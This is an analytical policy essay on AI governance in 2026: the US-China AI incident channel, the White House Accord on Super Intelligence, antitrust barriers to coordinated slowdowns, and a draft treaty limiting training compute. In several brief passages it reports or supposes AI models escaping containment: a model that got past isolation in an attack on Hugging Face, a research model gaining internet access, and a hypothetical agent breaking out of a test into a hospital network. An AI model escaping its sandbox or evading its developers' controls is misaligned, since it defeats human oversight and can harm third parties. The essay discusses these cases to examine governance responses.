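On 20 September, four days before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, and its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, writes that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded chip export controls, the subject China most wanted to reopen. The official Chinese account, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

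China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had also held talks about AI in May 2024. On 24 September, before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI must always remain under human control.

Their governments nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House announced both in a fact sheet issued late on 25 September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China confirmed them the next day. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

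The two announcements differ slightly in terminology. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI. More seriously, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

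On 10 November Bessent described the American aims more fully, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still pending and that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is unclear whether a separate November round took place.

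Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military operations. A drone's choice of a single target would fall under the first wording but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week later that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The leaders expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

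### Whether any company took part

No frontier AI company appears to have taken part in these talks. Stanciuc names only officials as participants. The New York meeting took place at JPMorgan's headquarters only because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of the surrounding area, and the bank did not join the discussions. Huang attended the summits in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, which gave him access to both leaders. There is no sign that he negotiated on AI safety, and his company's main interest was selling chips.

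Stanciuc cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that American officials intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The companies would then be supplying information for an agreement they had neither negotiated nor signed.

An incident channel would depend on companies. If an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital network, OpenAI would have to notice, work out what the agent had done and tell the US government. Officials would then decide whether the incident was serious enough to alert Beijing. The channel would speed up only the last of these steps. Australia was not warned until September, and a channel could not have made that warning come sooner, so governments would still have to make companies report quickly.

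The negotiation may have gone faster because companies were absent. Bessent proposed the channel on a Sunday, and both governments had announced it by the following Saturday. But as in Seoul, the negotiators agreed quickly because they left the hard questions open. Listing the incidents that trigger an alert would require technical knowledge that companies have and diplomats mostly lack, and two months later no such list was public.

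### A deal smaller than the companies wanted

In the two-level bargaining of September 2026, reluctance to accept restraint came mainly from the governments. The heads of several American companies wanted more restraint than either Trump or Xi did.

| Measure | Requested by | Result by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about serious incidents | Altman and Amodei | Agreed, without a published threshold |
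| Common tests for advanced models | Altman and Amodei | The US expected to exchange testing practices with China |
| A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Amodei | No agreement reported |
| Ways for states to verify commitments | Amodei | No agreement reported |
| A limit on the speed of development | Altman and Amodei | Both leaders rejected it |

Only the options near the top of the table were acceptable to both governments. The companies were willing to accept options further down, but this did not help because neither leader was. Trump could also cite Huang and Zuckerberg as counterexamples if anyone told him that the industry wanted a slowdown.

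The American proposal in the first row came before Amodei's request at the Security Council, which Roytburg notes it resembled. Bessent put the idea to the Chinese delegation on 20 September, and Amodei spoke on 23 September. The attack on Hugging Face gave both governments reason enough to want a warning system. The companies' campaign may have made the subject more urgent, but the timing does not show that it did.

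Altman and Amodei might have done better with a threat, such as refusing to train larger models until the governments agreed. But the US government's order to Anthropic in June had already shown that the government had more leverage than the companies.

American support for restraint made China less confident that American companies would comply, because many people in China saw the proposal as a way of keeping them behind. Americans' willingness to accept a wider range of agreements makes a deal easier only if the Chinese side believes it is genuine.

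### Alarm, advantage and distrust

One explanation for the companies' request is that they were frightened. The timing supports this, since the letter and the essay followed a summer of rapid progress and a serious incident. The list of signatories supports it too, since more than a thousand employees at rival companies signed the letter, including senior scientists whose own research could be restricted as a result. Many of them presumably own shares in their employers, but a general slowdown is an indirect way to raise the value of those shares.

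The companies' conduct fits this explanation less well. Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing new models. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but notes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public"; Anthropic was then preparing to sell its shares on the stock market. Amodei answers that a company that holds back while others race only hands them the technology.

Critics attribute the call for a slowdown to commercial self-interest. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the essay was an attempt to "hang on to a vanishing market lead" as Chinese models caught up. Roytburg adds that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing and verification requirements that Altman and Amodei proposed. Amodei's text gives the critics some support, because he promises developers time to work on safety without losing commercial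 advantage or the American lead.

Alarm and a wish to protect a lead can easily coexist as motives for the companies' calls for a slowdown. If protecting a lead were the only motive, the leading companies should favour a slowdown and the others should resist it. Zuckerberg's dissent fits that pattern, but Musk's support does not, since his AI company is behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though he gives up nothing by making a favourable comment. Alarm best explains the timing of the calls, while commercial and national advantage helps explain why the plan starts with coordination among democracies and leaves chip controls in place.

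The governments may have refused because they distrusted the people asking. Amodei was poorly placed to persuade either government. Kahn (2026) recounts that in August the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, had accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Beijing had reason to dislike Amodei because he had long advocated cutting off China's access to chips.

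But competition between the United States and China probably explains the failure of the request better than distrust of the companies or dislike of Amodei does. The US government also rejected global controls when scientists and friendly governments argued for them at the UN. Both governments did accept an incident channel, which the companies also liked, and which would not slow either country down.

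Distrust could still matter if companies became parties. If a company signed an agreement with China while lobbying Washington to deny China chips, Beijing might reasonably demand that the lobbying stop. Anthropic would be unlikely to accept that demand, because it regards the chip controls as a safety measure.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf, who studies political communication, objects to AI companies designing their own restraints. He thinks Amodei's proposals are potentially good in outline, but says they all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. He argues that governments should instead use the powers they have. He mentions an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

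Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares with the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it, and that monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that if Anthropic paid evaluators similar salaries, they would depend on the company they were checking, and that if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply to work there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron, which failed to stop a huge fraud.

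Part of this is unfair to Amodei, who asked in the same essay for governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. In late November he went further and set out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, covering risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, and pacing more generally. Someone who wanted the industry to regulate itself would not ask for most of these to become law. Karpf could answer that a company that drafts the law still shapes it to suit itself, which is a fair concern about any adviser.

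Evaluators without legal powers are also somewhat useful before legislation passes. Anthropic can withdraw their access, but outsiders would notice, and the company would have to explain why. This safeguard is weaker than bank supervision but stronger than a promise that nobody can check.

The pay problem is harder to solve, even with public money. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. That would pay 210 people $400,000 each and leave nothing for computers or offices. So a public regulator would probably still borrow expertise from the industry, and its independence would have to come from its legal powers and from rules about staff moving between the regulator and the industry.

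IFP's other proposals suggest a division of labour in which companies contribute engineering and governments set the thresholds. The centre would write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. It would also lead a consortium with companies to build and test verification technology, including a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. The US government would use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance. This division meets much of Karpf's objection, though a company that builds the measuring equipment can still influence what it measures.

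### What the companies did alone

OpenAI paused training twice. In August it described a two-week pause and tighter security following the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the second pause to 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. On the fourth day of that pause, Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. Roytburg remarks that this undercuts the industry's usual claim to be trapped in a race.

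OpenAI's two pauses undercut the claim only a little, since both were short responses to the company's own failures. OpenAI decided what to stop, when to stop and when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

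Anthropic's later delay was different because no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the longest and most expensive phase of training, by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects would continue. Anthropic also suspended the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into further capabilities.

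The six-week delay is consistent with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause, because a company loses far less from a short delay than from an open-ended halt. The delay suggests that a company will sometimes restrain itself without waiting for its rivals if its losses are limited and it can choose the timing.

The benefit was limited too. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the 42 days that Anthropic gave up. An effect this small is plausible because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay and its competitors do not stop. If such delays simply added up, it would take about 120 to 180 of them to gain one of the extra years that Amodei had hoped for in September. The estimate depends on the group's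 assumptions about who is ahead and how research turns into capability, but even an effect ten times larger would be less than five weeks.

Lifland (2026), writing for the same group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed Amodei's essay but disagreed with him about what should follow. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and, on Lifland's reading, implies that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland believes that making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

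Lifland's plan relies on China treating an American pause as a sign of good faith, and the reaction to Amodei's first essay gives some reason to doubt this. But Beijing was responding to a proposal from a company that was still releasing models and lobbying for chip controls. A long and visible halt would be much harder to dismiss as a trick, though no company has yet paused long enough to test whether China would respond differently.

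## The White House accord and antitrust limits on company agreements

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei called for a slower pace of development, he and the leaders of five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the US–China talks had produced a document signed by both a head of government and AI companies. The companies promised to check their models more carefully, but the accord did not limit the pace of development. Companies that wanted such a limit could not safely agree to one among themselves, because deals of this kind between rivals are highly suspect under competition law.

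### What the six companies signed

Trump signed the accord with Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the same White House lunch, but *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that their companies did not sign.

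The White House accord is fewer than 400 words long. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives a full account of it. Each company promises four layers of control and audit.

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
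2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

If an OpenAI agent tried to break out of a test, for example, the controls should catch it. If they failed, the internal team and the auditor should find out why, and the board committee should insist on a fix. None of the four layers requires the company to tell a government.

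Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories already had several of these practices in place, but they did not always work. For example, the model behind July's attack on Hugging Face had got past an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

Zuckerberg, one of the company chiefs, wrote the first draft of the accord. Gold (2026) first reported, in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, that the idea came from a conversation Zuckerberg had at the state dinner for Xi Jinping. He circulated a draft before the lunch, Huang gathered support for it, and the signatures followed within a week of the dinner. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "an accord that the whole industry could come to". He had dissented from the calls for a slowdown, so a text that both he and Amodei would sign was never likely to include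 one. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

### What "morally binding" means in law

In the terms used here, the accord is a pledge. It is not law and contains no mechanism for holding a company liable for a breach, as New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) notes. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but neither description gives it legal force. He also stressed that he had signed "as president", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, but a president cannot make law by signing a joint statement. The accord does not look much like a contract either, since all four layers are duties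 of the companies and the government promises nothing in return.

A pledge can still have some legal consequences. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish companies that failed to comply, but added that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside". In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. A company that advertised an independent audit it never had would run a real risk of FTC action, but one that announced it was leaving the accord would probably be safe.

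The last paragraph of the accord leaves room for legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. This doesn't commit anyone to support a bill, but a signatory that has promised to arrange an outside audit would find it awkward to tell Congress that such audits are unworkable.

### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the White House's AI task force. A Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House statement on what they agreed.

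| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will put its controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Outsiders will be able to check the first of these promises quickly, by seeing whether each company has an auditor by New Year. The later promises are less firm. The board committee may meet on the day the standards are due, when there will be little compliance to review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Each company also chooses its own auditor, which raises the same doubts about independence as Anthropic's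 embedded evaluators.

### The commitments of 2023

The accord had an American predecessor in the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from seven companies in July 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced commitments from eight more that September. Some of these commitments called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Three years later, the accord also named no auditor and no penalty.

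Companies kept the 2023 promises unevenly. In the study mentioned earlier, which was based on companies' public behaviour, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum did much better than the other ten. Four of the accord's six signatories are Forum members, so they will probably do most of what they have promised. The other two signatories, Nvidia and xAI, are harder to predict. The remaining Forum members, Microsoft and Amazon, have promised nothing this time.

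The 2023 commitments did not stop the government from making binding rules. Three months after the first commitments, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments in that officials now meet the companies about deadlines, but the companies in 2023 had also promised to test their products before release.

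### Whether the accord helps or hinders an international deal

Trump's adviser David Sacks thinks companies can act without one. On 13 September, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had urged the two companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. He wanted to discipline developers through product liability rather than a system of official approvals. He welcomed the accord as "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence", after the 1944 conference that designed the post-war monetary system. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that he also said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

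Speed is the best argument for this position. The companies agreed on a text within a week, and their auditors may find a dangerous fault long before the United States and China settle which incidents should trigger an alert. Altman, whose company signed, called the accord "much better than nothing" (Stan, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). The comparison with Bretton Woods is poor, though, because representatives of 44 countries met there and designed institutions that governments then created by treaty, while the accord involves one country. All six signatories can also keep the accord perfectly and go on racing one another and China.

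The accord might also give Washington a reason not to seek an international deal. British ministers used the Seoul pledges this way, citing them when asked about binding rules. An American official could now answer a foreign request for mandatory testing by pointing to six companies that have already agreed to audits. On the day of the signing, Trump said of cooperation with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

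But Trump rejected a slowdown two weeks before the accord existed, so the accord cannot have caused his refusal. At most, it makes the refusal easier to defend. The timing of another document also suggests that the obstacle is something other than the accord. On 21 September, according to New Vision, more than 20 states, including Germany and Canada, called for compulsory tests and outside reviews of frontier models. The United States and China, where nearly all the frontier companies are based, did not sign, and neither government needed an accord as a reason. Britain, France and Russia did not sign either.

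If governments later made outside reviews compulsory, companies that had already hired auditors could comply sooner. The accord could therefore help a future agreement on testing to be implemented faster. It would do little for an agreement on the speed of development, because none of its controls measures or limits how fast a company builds its next model.

### How competition law treats a joint slowdown

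The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some deals between competitors outright, chiefly those that fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, even if the companies can show that no harm resulted. For most other arrangements, such as joint research and technical standards, judges weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

A deal among AI companies to wait six months between models closely resembles a limit on output. A court might hesitate to condemn it outright, since the market is new and the motive unusual, but a safety motive would probably still not save it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court held that Congress had already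 chosen competition, and that an industry with reasons for an exception should take them to Congress.

Losing such a case is expensive because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose companies with 50 million paying subscribers agreed to hold back their new models for six months, and a court valued each subscriber's loss at $2 a month. The total loss would be $600 million, and the award would be $1.8 billion.

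European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment", with exceptions for some agreements that benefit consumers. A pause in frontier training could easily count as a limit on technical development.

The risk under American law depends on what exactly the companies do together.

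| Conduct | Likely treatment under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One company pauses on its own | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Several companies jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Lawful, because courts protect joint lobbying |
| Companies share incident reports or write common tests | Probably lawful, if they leave out prices and launch plans |
| Companies agree on a minimum delay between models | Probably unlawful without a statute |

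The accord's promise of regular meetings on safety standards belongs in the third row. If executives used one of those meetings to agree on how long each company would wait before its next release, that agreement would belong in the fourth.

Sacks's advice to slow down without conditions is therefore legally sound, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some work on their own. But a company loses far more by stopping alone than by stopping with its rivals. The companies would be likely to keep a promise to halt only if their rivals halted too, and competition law prevents them from arranging that privately.

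### The dispute over a waiver

According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and Altman replied in effect that safety work need not wait for one. They disagree less than it seems. Altman is probably right about shared tests and incident reports, since the Frontier Model Forum has published joint guidance for years without an exemption. He would be wrong about a common delay, which would need a waiver.

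Fear of antitrust enforcement can also stop lawful cooperation. Lawfare argues that the perception that enforcers might act is enough to deter risk-averse companies. It suggests that Congress could create safe harbours for safety work, or copy the antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Felstead (2025) likewise thinks, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that fear of antitrust scrutiny may prevent joint testing and pooling of resources even when these are demonstrably beneficial, and looks for ways to permit them without abandoning the core of competition policy.

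These requests are modest compared with the one in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes companies approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration suspects the companies of digging a "moat", business slang for whatever keeps competitors out. That suspicion is reasonable, because a market leader gains if everyone agrees to stay where they are. It would gain far less from a waiver for talks about test results.

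Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. The two requests can be consistent, since legislation may take years and an antitrust exemption could cover the interim. But a company that sincerely wanted only a stopgap should accept an expiry date and a government official's presence at its discussions with other companies. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord, so he is well placed to offer those terms.

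Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao are blunter in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), where they call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until better leadership arrives in Washington. Their charge is hard to prove, because a company with honest fears would ask for much the same thing as one protecting its lead. The charge is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow, but a real slowdown would still need one.

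The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered the business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would suit testing and incident reports, where the companies mainly need reassurance. It would not make a joint delay legally safe, because customers could still sue even if a regulator promised not to.

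### The subscribers' lawsuit

Chatbot subscribers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on 18 September. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

The claim looks weak on that description. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs in American courts have had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour by competitors. Much of what Amodei and Altman said was also a request to government, which the law protects. Both companies released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace, so it is hard to argue that they had conspired to withhold them.

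The plaintiffs' case could be stronger if private messages showed that the companies had discussed how long to wait. The plaintiffs may also cite the companies' actions after the suit. OpenAI paused its most advanced training on 20 September and, as Rugaber and colleagues report, halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September. Anthropic announced the delay to its next model in November. Each company gave its own reasons for stopping, and rivals may lawfully respond to the same danger at about the same time. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage statements that would help a government negotiate. If an executive announces "we will stop if they stop," diplomats learn which terms the company could accept, but a plaintiff could call the statement an invitation to collude.

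### Whether a statute or treaty would solve the problem

If Congress ordered every frontier company to wait six months between models, the companies would be obeying a law, so there would be no agreement among them to challenge. The law would also cover companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement, just as Microsoft and Amazon refused to join the accord. An antitrust exemption is weaker because it permits companies to agree without requiring them to. It also lets them choose the length of the delay, which is the main concern in the complaint about moats.

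Political support without a statute would not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. The president's signature on the accord would not be a defence either if the companies later used their meetings to agree on a pause.

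Congress has previously protected companies that help carry out an international agreement. In 1974 a group of oil-importing states created the International Energy Agency, partly to share oil in an emergency, which required oil companies to cooperate on deliveries. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 gave American oil companies a limited antitrust defence for this cooperation and required the antitrust authorities to take part in developing the arrangements. A similar clause could let AI companies plan a pause with officials present, while leaving price-fixing illegal.

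An American statute would not protect companies from European or Chinese competition law, so an international pause needs each government to require or permit it. A treaty can oblige them all to do so. The treaty should also state explicitly what companies must do, as a dispute over vitamin C shows. American buyers sued Chinese producers in 2005 for fixing prices and limiting exports, and the producers replied that Chinese law had required it. The courts argued for years about what Chinese law required, and the producers won on appeal in 2021.

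The legal risk therefore depends on a company's role. A regulated company faces little risk, because its duty comes from the state. A company that became a party would be making a promise to its rivals as well as to governments, and would want each country's implementing law to protect it. Signatories of a companion agreement would face the most risk, because they would be competitors contracting to hold back a product. Congress would probably have to legislate for a restraint agreement anyway, so drafting an extra clause to protect them need not take long. But the clause would give opponents another provision to fight during ratification, and the companies could not safely begin their joint pause until it passed.

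## Binding companies only through law: a draft treaty and the EU code of practice

If the law orders a company to slow down, the company does not need an antitrust exemption or a part in the treaty negotiations. Under most treaties that affect industry, states promise each other a result, and each state then uses its own law to obtain it from the companies on its territory.

### How a promise between states reaches a company

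Suppose states agree that nobody may train a model above a certain size without an outside test. Each legislature first passes a statute, because in most countries a treaty alone does not let a regulator fine a company. The statute names a regulator, and companies must apply to it for a licence before starting a large training run. Belfield suggests that the application could contain a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear plants already have to supply safety cases.

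The regulator then has to check that nobody is training without a licence. In one method Belfield describes, auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run. The auditors learn only whether the chip is in use, so the company's code and data stay private. If they find an illegal run, the regulator stops it and penalises whoever is responsible.

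Throughout this process the company deals with its own government. It can lobby over the statute and challenge a refusal in court, but it normally has no standing before the treaty's bodies.

### What a state owes when a company breaks the rule

Under the general rules in the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a state is responsible for the conduct of its own officials and for private conduct that it directs or controls. When a company acts without that direction or control, the state is responsible only for its own failures, such as not passing a law it had promised or ignoring a violation it knew about.

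The classic case concerns a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and set rules for how the plant had to operate. The company was not a party to the case, but the ruling changed how it ran its business. However, Canada had agreed to arbitrate, which neither the United States nor China is likely to do over AI.

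How much a state must do depends on what it promised. A state that sponsors a company to explore the deep seabed, for example, must "ensure" that the company follows the rules. In a 2011 opinion, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read this as a duty of due diligence, meaning that the state must pass suitable laws and make a serious effort to enforce them. If it has done so and the company breaks the rules anyway, the state is not liable, and the judges accepted that some damage might then go uncompensated.

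In the earlier example, an American company started a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP without the required outside test. If the agreement required only due diligence from the United States, China would probably have no claim if the US government had inspected the data centre and stopped the run as soon as it discovered the deception, but would have a good claim if the government knew about the run and let it continue. The agreement could instead make each state liable for every forbidden run, however careful the state had been. That would reassure China, but the US Senate might well refuse to accept liability for a company that had lied to its own government.

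A run that a government ordered would count as that government's own act. Owning a company is not enough to establish this, so if a Chinese state-owned developer broke the limit, the United States would have to show that Beijing had directed the run or failed to prevent it.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is close to the most extreme version of this approach. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and want to prevent its development until it can be made safe, which could take decades.

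An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would keep the registers and coordinate the inspections, subject to a veto by either country. Other states could join, and only members would have access to AI chips in significant quantities. Companies would do most of the work, although all the formal duties fall on states.

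| Subject | Duty of each state | What a company would then have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training (Article IV) | Ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and report any above 10²² before they start | Give inspectors access to all training code and data, and wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Existing chips (Article V) | Within 120 days, bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities | Declare its chips, admit inspectors, and get clearance before moving or scrapping any |
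| New chips (Article VI) | Allow monitoring of chip production and refuse most exports to non-members | Admit monitors to its factories and sell only with authorisation |
| Use of chips (Article VII) | Accept continuous checks on site | Declare what its chips are doing, and switch them off if nobody can verify it |
| Research (Articles VIII and IX) | Ban or monitor work on better training methods and AI chips, and punish violations | Drop banned projects, open others to review, and let American and Chinese officials interview its researchers |
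| Informants and inspections (Article X) | Protect whistleblowers and open a suspected site within 24 hours | Stop using secrecy agreements to silence them, and admit inspectors at a day's notice |

The training limit would end a frontier company's main business of training new frontier models. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in the earlier example, and even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ to train. OpenAI could keep selling access to its existing models, but they would become dated because any further training of them could use no more than 10²³ FLOP.

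The limit on chips follows from the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore carry out a run that should have been monitored, but a banned run would take them years.

The limits on research are the most unusual part of the draft. Scher and colleagues include them reluctantly, because better algorithms would otherwise weaken the limit on training. They cite a trend of algorithms becoming three times more efficient each year. At that rate, after four years of unrestricted research, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that needs about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

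### Where the draft depends on companies

States would struggle to keep these promises without help from the companies. The technical body has to list the training techniques it allows, and many of the people who understand those techniques work for frontier developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would also need someone to explain the code they were reading, and a company that resented the agreement could hand over everything they asked for without explaining it.

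The draft deals with uncooperative companies mostly by bypassing their managers. Inspectors would measure power and network traffic, rerun some of the declared computations to check the results, and interview researchers. Governments would offer asylum to informants. The United States and China could also place auditors inside companies that used to do AI research. These auditors would resemble the evaluators that Amodei has invited into Anthropic, but the company could not ask them to leave, and some would work for a foreign government.

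Companies would get very little say in return. They would have no seat on either body, and only states could raise a dispute. If a Chinese inspector refused to approve a training run at Google, the draft would give Google no way to appeal. Companies' one clear chance to influence decisions is in the rules on research, which let the technical body redraw the boundary of what is banned after a request from "researchers or organizations".

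American companies would have more influence at home. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could take control of chips under its power to seize property for public purposes, but would owe their owners compensation. They also note that nobody has settled whether the United States can constitutionally keep privately generated nuclear research secret, which is the closest precedent for a ban on AI research. Companies would surely take both questions to court.

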